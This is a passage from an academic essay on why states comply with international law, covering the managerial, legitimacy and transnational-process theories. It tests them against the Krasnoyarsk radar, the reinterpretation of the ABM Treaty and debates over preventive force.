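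The purpose was to give each side warning. Large radars take longer to build than any other part of a missile defence, so a state that wanted to defend its whole territory would have to start building them first, years in advance. Shultz explained this to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, in September 1988. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records him as saying that "we could see them coming".

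The Soviet Union nevertheless built a radar near Krasnoyarsk, seven hundred kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Siberia. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) explains the choice using the account of two former Soviet arms control experts. A lawful site, such as Norilsk in the far north, had harsh weather and no infrastructure for construction. The defence minister and the General Staff preferred the cheaper inland site, and the government could claim that the radar was for tracking objects in space. Soviet leaders therefore understood the rule and could have obeyed it at greater expense.

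The two governments argued about the radar for years. Soviet officials countered with charges against American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain. The National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, a memorandum that six senior Soviet officials signed in November 1987, proposed that both sides drop their claims. As a last resort, it suggested dismantling the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries agreed not to withdraw from the treaty for ten years.

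The United States rejected such compromises. In 1988 it declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. It also considered calling the radar a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to abandon the treaty. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, then offered to turn the site into an international centre for space research. Nitze and Timbie advised that both antennas and the buildings under them had to be removed, so that rebuilding would take as long as the negotiators of 1972 had intended.

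In September 1989 Gorbachev promised President Bush in a letter to take the radar down unconditionally, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). A month later Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", was "an open violation", according to the paper's *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Demolition was under way by May 1990. The ABM Treaty stayed in force throughout, and the United States did not announce its withdrawal until December 2001, according to Pikayev's *U.S.-Russian Missile Defense Cooperation*.

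In the Chayeses' view, jawboning worked here because the Soviet government ran out of excuses and preferred conceding to open defiance. But the United States had also made the radar's removal a condition of a strategic arms treaty that Gorbachev badly wanted, and withholding something a state wants is a form of punishment. Because the Americans argued and applied pressure at the same time, the case cannot show which worked. It does show that a state can get a deliberate breach reversed without using force or giving up the treaty. The United States could spend years on it because an unfinished radar was not yet a danger to anyone.

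### The objection that treaties require little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) wrote the best-known reply to the managerial model, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation*. They agree with the model that states generally comply and that other states seldom punish them when they don't, but they deny that this makes punishment unimportant. They explain why with a story about school orchestras.

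Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect the parties to break. Compliance may therefore be high partly because of the treaties they choose. A school board member could overlook a similar choice when checking whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras have lost 75 per cent of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The players make few mistakes in either, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But orchestras with little time to rehearse may play Haydn instead of Mahler, because Haydn is easier to play without mistakes.

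Downs and colleagues call the missing variable "depth of cooperation," meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They admit that any estimate is crude, since nobody can observe a world without the treaty. One method is to compare a treaty's terms with conditions when the parties signed it.

Their model of tariffs shows why depth matters. Two states each impose tariffs of 100 per cent. Both would gain if both cut them, but each would gain more by keeping its own tariffs high while the other cut. The only deterrent is that if one cheats, the other will raise its tariffs again for some number of periods, here taken as years. Let C be a state's yearly gain when both comply, and D its gain in a year when it alone cheats, each measured against having no treaty. If cheating brings n years of punishment, a state does better to comply as long as

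D − C ≤ C(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

The left side is the extra gain from cheating. The right side is the cooperation lost during the punishment, reduced by the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next year's benefit is worth today. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95. At that value, a cheat loses about 1.85 times the treaty's yearly benefit if the punishment lasts two years, and 19 times if it never ends.

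Two years of punishment are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. As the cuts deepen, the profit from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Even endless punishment cannot support a cut deeper than 37.19 per cent. That figure depends on the payoffs assumed in the model and is not a prediction of real tariffs. The more robust result is that, where each side is tempted to cheat, a more ambitious treaty needs a stronger threat of punishment.

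Several arms treaties look shallow by this measure. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers roughly where it stood, and the second allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. By contrast, Downs and colleagues describe the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s as highly ambitious and often deliberately breached. The United States converted two ships into aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons despite a limit of 33,000, and Japan and Italy each built a cruiser a fifth larger than announced.

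High compliance can also be an accident. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires many states only to continue not building nuclear weapons, and that former Soviet republics met environmental targets because their economies had collapsed. He also reports that under the whaling quotas, the standard example of perfect compliance, the Soviet Union systematically falsified its catch data and may have killed far more whales than its quota allowed.

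Supporters and critics of the managerial model both cite oil tankers as evidence. For decades governments failed to stop tankers discharging oily water at sea. In 1978 they began to require separate ballast tanks on new ships, and compliance rose to nearly 100 per cent. The Chayeses emphasise that inspectors could easily check for the tanks. Downs and colleagues add that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Owners presumably cared about inspection because it could lead to detention.

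*Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) offers broader, suggestive evidence for enforcement. It reports on fifty environmental agreements, only ten of which provided for specific sanctions, fines or domestic enforcement. Agreements that had changed behaviour more tended to have stronger enforcement provisions, with a correlation of 0.74. Downs calls the measure of behaviour change crude and the data a small first step. The correlation does not prove that enforcement caused the change, because governments that were serious about a problem may have written strong rules and obeyed them. But Downs rightly points out that if a threat deters everyone, nobody has to carry it out, so rare punishment is as consistent with successful deterrence as with enforcement being irrelevant.

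### A test on air pollution

Under the Gothenburg Protocol of 1999, European states agreed to meet limits on several air pollutants by 2010. Tveit (2018), in *Can the management school explain noncompliance with international environmental agreements*, used the protocol to test the Chayeses' three causes of noncompliance, and found that the text was clear and that the parties had not disagreed about its meaning. States with more political capacity did not comply better. The parties had had enough time to comply, and unexpected developments explained only a small part of the breaches.

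This result matters because pollution treaties are where the managerial model should fit best. But it covers only one protocol among fairly capable states, and a lack of capacity may matter more in poorer ones. The result also doesn't prove the rival enforcement school right. In *Norms, Incentives, or Deadlines*, a companion article on Norway, Tveit (2018) judged that Norwegian policy fitted that school badly too. Norway fell far short of its target for nitrogen oxides, yet it introduced a tax on these emissions in 2007, when it was too late to meet the deadline. A government that cared only about costs might have done nothing.

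### Decisions to attack

The model fits decisions about war much less well than decisions about pollution. The Chayeses observe that every state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Every state can also refrain from bombing its neighbour. The model can help explain why a weak government fails to stop armed groups from crossing its border, but ordering an attack is different. Time lags don't excuse an attack either, since no government needs a transition period to stop invading.

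The remaining cause is ambiguity, and Article 51 is very ambiguous. The managerial remedy is to clarify the rule, but Downs doubts that states want clarity in such cases. Negotiators often leave a text vague because they could not agree on anything more precise, and a state that wants to break the rule can later use the vagueness to justify itself. The American arguments about a continuing war with Iran show how a government can use legal uncertainty to defend an attack, but they do not show that the uncertainty caused the attack.

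Ambiguity can weaken restraint even when everyone acts in good faith. If a ministry's lawyers think the law is unclear, they have less reason to object to a plan. A clearer rule would give them more reason to object, but this would help only if the government listens to its lawyers.

Jawboning is also too slow. At Krasnoyarsk it took years, but demolishing the radar undid the breach, whereas an air strike that has killed a country's leaders cannot be undone. Other governments would have to make their case before the attack, which they cannot do if they do not know about the plan. Tolerating small breaches does not help either. The ABM Treaty survived one illegal radar because the basic bargain held, but a single strike on a nuclear power could start the war that the ban on force exists to prevent.

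The objection about depth also applies to the ban on force. The ban demands little of a state with no wish to attack anyone, but it may be the deepest commitment of a government that thinks a rival will soon be able to destroy it. The tariff model implies that this government's commitment would need the strongest threat of punishment behind it. Yet the threat deters a government less if it doubts it has a future. With a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.95, endless punishment is equivalent to losing one year's benefit instead of nineteen.

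The Chayeses did not offer the model as a theory of war. They allow for deliberate breaches, especially when the circumstances behind the original bargain have changed significantly, for example because a rival is close to having a decisive weapon. They claim that legal argument had some influence in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but that influence came through advice inside one government rather than the management of a treaty.

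### Removing the reason to attack

The managerial approach is more useful before anyone proposes an attack. States consider preventive force when they worry about what a rival is building and whether they will have a later chance to stop it. The radar rule in the ABM Treaty addressed both worries by letting each side see whether the other was building a national missile defence, years before it was ready. A government with years of warning has less reason to strike now, and officials who oppose a strike can argue for waiting.

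Transparency may even deter a state that intends to break the rules. Downs and colleagues quote the Chayeses' argument that a violator can expect to benefit less if it is likely to be discovered, whether or not sanctions follow. This should hold for a surprise attack, which loses much of its value if the victim sees the preparations. Transparency would matter less to an attacker strong enough not to need surprise.

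Hotlines and rules for emergencies deal with a different danger, that one side mistakes an accident for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963. They added an agreement on nuclear accidents in 1971 and one on incidents at sea in 1972. Downs accepts that rules for emergencies at sea and reporting nuclear accidents need little enforcement, because neither side gains by breaking them. Supporters and critics of the managerial model therefore both expect states to comply with such rules without much enforcement. Both would also expect these arrangements to fail against a government that has already chosen war, since it could use a hotline to lie.

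Inspection is harder to arrange because governments dislike being inspected. Shultz told Shevardnadze that mandatory on-site inspection of missile defence tests would not work, since both countries had sensitive facilities. The Chayeses note that when the Soviet Union accepted almost unlimited on-site inspection in 1987, the United States drew back from its earlier demand for it. AI laboratories would probably raise the same objection to inspectors.

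Inspection can also confirm a fear, as when members of the US Congress visited Krasnoyarsk and found the kind of radar they had expected. It then matters whether there is time to do something short of an attack. In the 1970s American pressure persuaded South Korea and Taiwan to give up plants that could have produced plutonium for weapons, but both relied on the United States for their security. North Korea did not rely on the United States. It accepted inspection in 1992 after pressure from several governments, but tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

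## Franck's legitimacy theory and the pull towards compliance

Consultation and inspection can remove some reasons for an attack, but they do not explain why a minister might feel bound by the ban on force. Thomas Franck, who wrote "Who Killed Article 2(4)?", spent much of his later career on that question. In *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988), he called it surprising that "nations ever obey" international law. Most states follow the rules much of the time, sometimes against their short-term interests, even though almost nobody can force them to as police and courts can force citizens.

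Some rules have a stronger compliance pull than others, meaning that governments feel more pressure to obey them. Franck thought the difference depended on how a rule reads, where it came from and how courts and officials apply it. He developed this theory in *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990) and restated it in *Fairness in International Law and Institutions* (1995).

Franck's 1995 version of the theory defines legitimacy as the attribute of a rule that leads people to believe it is fair because its makers and interpreters followed "right process". Each community has its own idea of right process. For states, Franck begins with four ground rules: states are sovereign and equal, only consent can restrict their sovereignty, consent is binding, and a state that joins the international community is bound by its basic rules whether or not it expressly agreed to them.

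Franck separates legitimacy from justice. He cites the psychologist Tom Tyler, whose research on Americans found that people may obey a law because they think it is just, or because they think the authority behind it has a right to command. These reasons can conflict. A minister might believe that bombing a tyrant's reactor would be just but still think that the rule against it binds the government.

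### Four indicators

Franck's first indicator is determinacy, or how clearly a rule sets out what states must do. He compares two definitions of the continental shelf, the seabed off a coast whose resources belong to the coastal state. The 1958 convention extended the shelf to a depth of 200 metres, or beyond that to any depth at which the seabed could be exploited. Better drilling technology could therefore enlarge the shelf, and Franck thought that in a sense this was no rule at all. The 1982 convention refers to the outer edge of the continental margin, a distance of 200 nautical miles, the thickness of sedimentary rock, and a limit 100 nautical miles beyond the line where the sea is 2,500 metres deep. This definition is much harder to read, but it is also much harder to evade because other governments can check a claim against a chart. The vaguer 1958 definition had the advantage of being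 able to adapt to new technology.

His other example is Nicaragua's case against the United States in the 1980s. When the United States accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, it attached the Connally reservation, which excluded "domestic" matters and let the United States decide what was domestic. Its lawyers considered using the reservation, which Franck believes would have ended the case. He argues that they didn't use it because no lawyer wanted to tell fifteen judges that an attack on Nicaragua's harbours was a domestic American matter. They instead argued that other international bodies were already dealing with the dispute, that it was political rather than legal, and that Nicaragua had never properly accepted the Court's jurisdiction. These arguments left the decision to the Court, which rejected them all.

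This is better evidence than most public justifications, because the lawyers gave up what looked like a complete defence. They may have done so partly because they expected the judges to reject it as made in bad faith. The example also concerns how a government argued, not whether it used force. The United States had already mined the harbours, and after losing on jurisdiction it refused to take further part in the case.

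Symbolic validation, the second indicator, covers the rituals, age and pedigree that mark a rule as an important part of the social order. UN peacekeepers in Cyprus or on the Golan Heights could not stop an army, but Franck thinks their blue helmets inhibit states far more than their weapons could. The symbol loses value when peacekeepers are drawn into the fighting. Old rules gain authority in a similar way. When Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran cited the embassy's past help for the Shah's secret police. Neither the Court nor the Security Council would accept this as an excuse, because they regarded diplomatic immunity as too important to the whole system.

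A rule has coherence if it treats like cases alike and fits the principles behind other rules. Franck imagines a plan to forgive the debts of poor countries whose names begin with A to M. The plan is clear, but nobody would respect it. Exceptions do not harm coherence if they have a principle behind them. World trade rules forbid a country to favour some trading partners over others, but a later exception allows rich countries to favour goods from poor ones. Franck considers this coherent because the rules were meant to increase trade for everyone.

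The last indicator, adherence, is a rule's connection to higher rules about how states make, interpret and apply law. One such rule is the duty to keep treaties. If it came only from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state could leave that convention and then ignore every other treaty it had signed. No government believes that states may do this, so Franck concludes that the duty comes with membership of the community of states. Another higher rule is that international law prevails over domestic law. The International Court of Justice reaffirmed it in 1988, after a new American law required the closure of the Palestine Liberation Organization's mission to the UN, contrary to the treaty on the UN's headquarters. The American judge, Stephen Schwebel, agreed.

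### Idiot rules and sophist rules

A clear, simple rule can produce an absurd result in a hard case, and Franck called such rules "idiot rules". Lawmakers can add qualifications to avoid the absurdity, but a clever government can then argue that one of them covers whatever it wants to do. Franck called these qualified rules "sophist rules".

The treaties against hijacking are close to the simple kind. They require a state to extradite or prosecute a hijacker, with no exception for a good motive. Franck describes the case of an East German who hijacked a Polish airliner to West Berlin, where an American court tried him because of the city's peculiar legal status. The West Berlin jury acquitted him of hijacking but convicted him of taking a hostage, and the judge, Herbert Stern, sentenced him to the nine months he had already served. The jury had in effect added a refugee exception to the treaty.

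Negotiators of the 1979 convention against hostage-taking considered flexible rules. Some delegations wanted to protect only "innocent" hostages, and Guinea's delegate gave Ian Smith, the leader of white-ruled Rhodesia, as an example of a guilty one. Under such a rule, every hostage-taker could decide whether his own victim was innocent. Tanzania proposed a narrower exception for liberation movements that the UN or a regional organisation had recognised, so hostage-takers could not decide for themselves whether it applied.

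Franck's remedy for the paradox is similar. A flexible rule can keep its pull towards compliance if an interpreter whom the parties trust decides what it means in each case. He argues that judges can soften a rigid rule without losing their authority if they reflect their society's values instead of their own. The remedy depends on finding such an interpreter, which is difficult for the ban on force.

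### Scoring the law on force

Article 2(4) is fairly determinate. In *When, If Ever, May States Deploy Military Force Without Prior Security Council Authorization?*, Franck reads it as a ban on every form of violence between states, so a government can't avoid the ban by saying that its air strikes were not a war. The words "if an armed attack occurs" in Article 51 are also clear when read strictly, because the only question is then whether the attack has begun.

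The imminence standard is less determinate. In *The Use of Force in International Law* (2003), Franck requires a state that strikes first to show that an "imminent and overwhelming" attack would have left it unable to defend itself. A government has to predict both the attack and its effects, and it can get these predictions wrong or invent them. The standard still rules out many strikes, such as one on a half-built reactor, which cannot be used in an imminent attack. In *The Power of Legitimacy and the Legitimacy of Power* (2006), Franck illustrates the difference between an imminent attack and a latent danger with a British cabinet paper of 1820. Lord Castlereagh, the foreign secretary, wrote that Britain would act against actual danger but not on "abstract and speculative Principles of Precaution".

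The ban does well on symbolic validation and on the part of adherence that concerns how states made the rule. It is in the founding treaty of the UN, and lawyers widely regard it as a peremptory norm. Security Council resolutions usually begin by citing the Charter and the Council's earlier decisions, and Franck thinks this is meant to strengthen the resolutions' authority. The letter that a state must send after using force in self-defence is another ritual. But such rituals take little effort, and a government can send the letter and still break the rule.

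The imminence standard gets its authority from practice rather than the UN Charter's text. Franck argues that the Charter's meaning changes as UN bodies apply it, and he cites the mild reaction to Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, supported the standard in 2005, writing that Article 51 fully covers imminent threats, but strict readers of the Charter still reject the standard.

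The law does worst on coherence. The Council authorised a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, but Russia vetoed a resolution against its own invasion of Ukraine. By Franck's test, this difference in treatment is acceptable only if it rests on a principle. One possible principle is that the UN should not start a war with a nuclear power, since such a war could be worse than the invasion. That may justify the Council in not fighting Russia, but it doesn't explain why Russia should be able to block a resolution that only condemns it, and it gives Russia no more right to attack than Iraq had.

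Franck's own account of practice adds to the problem. He lists seven kinds of force that the Charter did not envisage but that he believes UN bodies have condoned in some circumstances. One is force used to redress a "long-standing, egregious wrong", and the examples include India's seizure of Goa in 1961 and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974. Almost every government with a territorial claim thinks it has suffered such a wrong, so the category threatens to undo the ban on force. The Security Council's inaction over Goa is also poor evidence that states approved, because it followed a Soviet veto.

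In *The Jus ad Bellum in the age of weapons of mass destruction*, Franck describes the Charter as a bargain in which states gave up the use of force except in self-defence, and the UN was to protect them collectively in return. But members never gave the Security Council the standing forces envisaged in Article 43, and permanent members often used their vetoes. States must therefore still refrain from force without the promised protection, which gives a government that fears attack a better excuse for breaking the rule.

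### Waiting for the first blow

On the strict reading, Article 51 becomes an idiot rule when the first attack might destroy the victim's ability to respond. An invaded state can usually still fight, but a surprise nuclear attack might leave a state with a right of self-defence and no means of exercising it. Officials who generally respect the law would see little point in obeying, and other governments would hesitate to blame them. The rule's determinacy makes this worse, because nobody can pretend that it means something more sensible.

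A rule that barred force against an imminent attack would lose its pull towards compliance when a government was most tempted to break it. Allowing force in that situation restores some of the pull, because the government no longer has to choose between obeying the law and surviving.

Franck does not think that weapons of mass destruction entitle states to strike at any threat they perceive. By his figures, about ten million people died in the First World War and sixty million in the Second, and another world war could kill hundreds of millions. These weapons make it dangerous to wait, but they also increase the danger of a general right to strike first. If two nuclear powers both believed they had that right, each would have reason to fear that the other was about to strike.

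The case is harder when the danger is still developing and the last chance to stop it may come before any attack is imminent. American lawyers made this argument about Iran in April 2026. To a government that believes it, even the relaxed rule may seem to require waiting for defeat. But the argument holds only if waiting would be fatal, and often it wouldn't be. A country with missiles on submarines can suffer a nuclear attack and still retaliate, and its rival knows this. Whether the law seems absurd therefore depends partly on how well a state has protected its own forces.

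### A jury of governments

The states that founded the UN chose not to give the Charter a single interpreter. Greece proposed in 1945 that the International Court of Justice should have the final say on the Charter's meaning. The proposal won 17 of 31 votes in committee, short of the two-thirds it needed. A Dutch plan for an independent panel of eminent men, who would judge the Council's decisions by moral principles, had almost no support. The founders left each UN body to interpret the parts of the Charter it applied.

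Franck calls the task of weighing a state's excuse for using force the "jurying" function. He says the Court, the political bodies of the UN, regional organisations and public opinion all perform it, with most of the responsibility falling on diplomats. He accepts that diplomats serve their governments' interests, but argues that they also know each decision sets a precedent, so they make legal arguments even for political choices. A state that wants an exception has to prove the danger, its good motives and the proportionality of its response.

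Iraq shows why the evidence matters. In a September 2002 dossier, the British government suggested that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. After the invasion, David Kay, the former chief American weapons inspector, said that the banned weapons probably had not existed. Franck had thought the United States was sensible to obtain a unanimous Council vote for tough inspections before any resort to force. In 2006 he added that the Council had been careful never to endorse the invasion afterwards.

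In *Power v. Truth*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge objects to the whole idea. He accuses Franck of condoning violations of the Charter, and of subverting its limits on force, as long as a jury approves. Franck could answer that juries have always softened harsh rules, and that refusing every exception would reduce respect for the law more than allowing a few. But jurors in a criminal trial are not supposed to depend on the defendant, whereas many governments depend on the United States for weapons and trade. This may be one reason they criticised its 2026 attack on Iran so much less than international lawyers did.

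The jury also tends to reach its verdict after an attack, so it can restrain a state only if officials expect an unfavourable verdict and care about it. Bringing evidence to the Council beforehand would help, but a state planning a surprise attack is unlikely to do that.

### Is the theory circular?

Franck's 1988 article makes legitimacy depend on how states perceive a rule. If compliance is the only evidence of those perceptions, the theory is circular, because it uses compliance to explain compliance. It would also treat a new and disputed rule as illegitimate merely because some governments had not yet accepted it.

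Researchers can avoid circular reasoning by using the four indicators to rate a rule before they look at how states behave. Two readers could agree that the 1982 definition of the continental shelf is clearer than the 1958 one without knowing which states obeyed either. They could then check whether governments made fewer excessive claims under the clearer definition. Franck does not run this kind of test. He mostly argues from examples whose outcomes he already knows. In the Nicaragua case, he treats the lawyers' conduct as evidence that the word "domestic" was clear, although a dictionary would have given the same answer.

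Even if the ratings are independent, Franck gives no method for combining them. The ban on force, for example, has an impressive pedigree but a poor record of equal treatment, and it is unclear how much the second should count against the first.

States also break clear rules. The Soviet Union understood the rule on early-warning radars but broke it by building one at Krasnoyarsk, and diplomatic immunity was old and clear when Iran let militants keep American diplomats hostage. The European air pollution protocol that Tveit studied also had a clear text, but several parties missed their targets. Franck can reply that legitimacy is a matter of degree and that the pull towards compliance can be too weak to overcome other motives. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute unless the theory also makes a specific prediction, such as that states break clear rules less often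 than vague ones when the temptation is similar.

The theory might also predict that states face worse consequences for breaking a clear rule. Some evidence supports this. The Soviet government eventually ran out of excuses for its radar, and the Security Council unanimously called on Iran to release the hostages.

In *The Power of Legitimacy and the Legitimacy of Power*, Franck gives strong states a further reason to comply. A state that obeys a rule against its short-term interest makes itself "hostage" to the rule and so helps to deter others from breaking it. Breaking a rule makes it easier for other states to ignore that rule and others. This argument appeals to long-term interest more than to a sense of obligation. It should have some influence on a great power that expects to need the rule later, but much less on one that expects soon to be too strong for anyone to threaten.

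### Belief and practice

In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), the political scientist Ian Hurd defines legitimacy as an actor's belief that a rule or institution ought to be obeyed. He contrasts this with two other reasons to obey, fear of punishment and calculation of self-interest. A government that believes in a rule internalizes it, and the rule becomes part of how the government understands its own interests. Like Howse and Teitel, Hurd therefore rejects the search for governments that obeyed against their interests.

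Hurd's account avoids part of the circularity because the three motives lead to different behaviour. If states obey only from fear, they should cheat whenever nobody is watching. If they obey from self-interest, they should keep reassessing whether obedience benefits them. If they believe in the rule, they should obey from habit and need a special reason to break it. Cabinet minutes could show which motive a state was acting on.

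Hurd considers five ways of looking for legitimacy:

- measuring how often states comply;
- examining the reasons they give for complying;
- examining their excuses when they do not;
- seeing whether others defend a threatened institution;
- asking whether fear and self-interest alone could explain the order that exists.

Hurd admits that none of these approaches is conclusive. He chooses a version of the last and argues that states largely take one another's sovereignty for granted, which fits badly with the idea that constant fear or calculation drives them. A realist could answer that deterrence has worked for so long that governments no longer notice it. Hurd replies that the realist also needs evidence, because difficulty in proving one motive is no reason to assume another.

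Franck's account has two limitations when the decision is about war. He treats the state as a single actor that can hold beliefs, an assumption he himself calls contentious. A cabinet may contain one minister who has internalized the ban on force and another who sees it as an obstacle. Belief in legitimacy can also lead a government to break the law if it thinks a higher principle is at stake, as defenders of NATO's bombing over Kosovo believed.

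The Canadian international lawyers Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope give practice a larger role than Franck does in *Legitimacy and Legality in International Law* (2010). They take eight tests of legality from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. Rules should be general, public, clear, consistent, reasonably stable and possible to obey, should not apply retroactively, and should match what officials actually do. Brunnée and Toope argue that states feel a distinctly legal obligation when a rule rests on shared understandings, the rule meets these tests, and states keep applying it in a way that respects the tests.

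Most of these tests do not depend on whether states comply, which helps with the problem of circularity. They also help to explain why Article 51 is hard to apply to nuclear weapons, since a duty to wait for an attack that the state could not survive comes close to requiring the impossible. The last test does depend on compliance, because a rule fails it if officials routinely act against the rule. A single breach need not destroy the obligation, but Brunnée and Toope think that states have to maintain the practice through argument, criticism and correction.

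This makes the response to a breach nearly as important as the breach. Glennon judges whether a rule is dead mainly by what states do, whereas Brunnée and Toope also consider whether others demand reasons and reject bad ones. On their view, a government that stays silent about an ally's poor legal argument weakens the rule a little, and its own lawyers will have less to rely on the next time it considers an attack. A cabinet with only days to decide cannot rebuild the practice of demanding and testing reasons. It has to depend on officials who already take part in that practice, and ministers may choose not to consult them.

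## Koh's transnational legal process

Brunnée and Toope's theory depends on officials who already know how to test a legal argument and are willing to do it. In "Why Do Nations Obey International Law?" (1997), Harold Koh, a Yale law professor who was later the State Department's legal adviser under President Obama, tried to explain how governments come to have such officials. The article reviewed the Chayeses' *The New Sovereignty* and Franck's *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*. Koh thought both books dealt mainly with relations between governments and neglected what happens inside them.

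The Chayeses describe how other parties can talk a state into complying, but they say less about why it keeps complying after the talks end. Franck explains why governments feel more pressure to obey a fair rule, but not how that pressure reaches the official who writes a budget or a target list. Koh argues that a rule lasts once it becomes part of a country's own law and politics. An official who wants to break it then has to get past colleagues, legislators and perhaps judges, as well as foreign diplomats.

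### From a dispute to a domestic rule

Koh divides transnational legal process into three stages: interaction, interpretation and internalization. An interaction, such as a lawsuit, a diplomatic protest or a legislative hearing, forces somebody to interpret the rule. Whoever started the dispute then tries to get that interpretation adopted in the other side's own system. The next dispute starts from the new position, and Koh believes that repeating this process enough times changes what officials see as their country's interests.

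In a 1998 lecture, Koh listed six agents of internalization. EPPC's *Harold Koh's Transnationalism*, a hostile account from a conservative think tank, quotes the first two: "transnational norm entrepreneurs", who are private people or groups that campaign for a rule across borders, and "governmental norm sponsors", the officials who take up their cause. The third is the issue network, made up of experts, activists and officials in several countries who work on the same problem. The fourth is the courts, legislative committees and other bodies that declare what a rule means, and the fifth is the offices inside a government that check compliance. The sixth is the linkage between issues, which can make a breach in one area cause problems in another.

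Internalization takes three forms. It is social when a rule has so much public support that people generally obey it, political when a country's leaders adopt it as policy, and legal when it enters domestic law through a statute, a court ruling or an executive order. One can happen without the others. In 1993 Koh represented Haitian refugees whom the US Coast Guard was sending home without hearing their asylum claims, and he lost in the Supreme Court eight to one. The following year, under public pressure, President Clinton agreed to give such refugees hearings, so the rule against returning refugees to persecution gained some political force even though it had failed in court.

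### The reinterpretation of the ABM Treaty

Koh has also illustrated the theory with a security dispute. Article V of the ABM Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. In 1983 President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme of research into using lasers and other new technology, some of it in space, to destroy Soviet missiles. The treaty allowed research, but the programme would eventually need tests that Article V appeared to ban.

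On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the treaty permitted those tests. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had supplied the argument. A statement attached to the treaty required the two countries to discuss limits on any future systems based on "other physical principles". Sofaer inferred that Article V covered only the technology of 1972, so the two countries could develop and test newer systems but not deploy them. On the traditional reading, the statement dealt with new kinds of fixed, land-based defences and did not affect the ban on testing in space.

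McFarlane's announcement provoked the interaction. NATO allies, the Soviet government and members of Congress objected, as did Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators in 1972. The Chayeses also objected, calling the affair "The Great Reinterpretation Caper" in a law review article. Eight days after the broadcast, Secretary of State Shultz announced a compromise. The administration considered the broad reading fully justified, but would keep its programme within the narrow one.

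The dispute over interpretation then moved to the Senate. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee and had a strong reputation on defence, studied the classified negotiating record and the Senate's debates. In March 1987 he told the Senate that it had approved the treaty on the narrow reading.

The United States then internalized the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty. Late in 1987 Congress limited the programme's money to tests that fitted that reading. In 1988 the Senate approved a new treaty on intermediate-range missiles on condition that the United States interpret it as the president and the Senate had both understood it at the time of approval. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty in 1993.

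This is fairly good evidence that law restrained the administration. It wanted more freedom, people inside and outside it objected on legal grounds, and it held back. But it may have given up little at first, because the technology was years away from the forbidden tests. Many of the objectors also disliked missile defence or feared an arms race. The treaty gave them an argument that a supporter of missile defence could accept too, since a senator of either party might resent a president who rewrote a treaty alone.

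The treaty allowed either side to leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. President George W. Bush ended the treaty by giving notice in 2001. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued, and a federal judge dismissed the case. The earlier dispute had settled what the treaty meant but not whether a president could end it.

### Courts, secrecy and speed

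Shultz's compromise took only eight days, so the process can work quickly when officials and allies already share an interpretation. It did so in 1985 because McFarlane had gone on television. If he had sent a secret order to a laboratory, neither Gerard Smith nor the allies would have known to object. A government planning an air strike has good military reasons for similar secrecy.

Courts seldom help. In February 2003 a group of soldiers, parents of soldiers and members of Congress asked an American court to stop the coming invasion of Iraq. An appeals court ruled on 13 March that the dispute was not yet ready for judgment, and the invasion began a week later. American law also gives judges few grounds to intervene. According to the Center for International Policy's *Illegality without Consequences*, the Trump administration relied on a 1989 Justice Department memorandum for its Venezuela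 raid. The memorandum held that domestic law does not require the president to comply with the UN Charter, though it does not release the United States from its obligations to other countries. While the executive branch accepts the memorandum, a government lawyer can object that an attack would break international law and still be told that domestic law allows the president to order it.

The executive also controls the facts. Nunn could check Sofaer's claims against a written record more than ten years old, but a claim that a rival will have a weapon by the spring rests on recent intelligence, which the president's agencies collect and can withhold.

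Koh (2025) writes in *Concentration of Power in the Executive* that executive officials feel beleaguered and responsible for the country's safety, and find it faster to act alone and ask forgiveness afterwards. When he first worked in government, each department sent one lawyer to a meeting. Later the State and Justice departments still sent one each, but the defence and intelligence agencies might send ten, and he thinks this favoured military solutions over diplomatic ones. He adds that special forces, cyberweapons and AI allow a president to use force with almost no oversight from Congress.

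Outsiders therefore tend to object only after force has been used. The American Society of International Law, the main professional body in the field, condemned the raid on Venezuela two days after it happened and complained that the administration had failed to consult Congress (*Regarding United States Action in Venezuela*, 2026). Koh helped write the experts' letter against the Iran war, according to The New Nation, but Just Security's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026) appeared more than a month after the first strikes.

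### What earlier rounds leave behind

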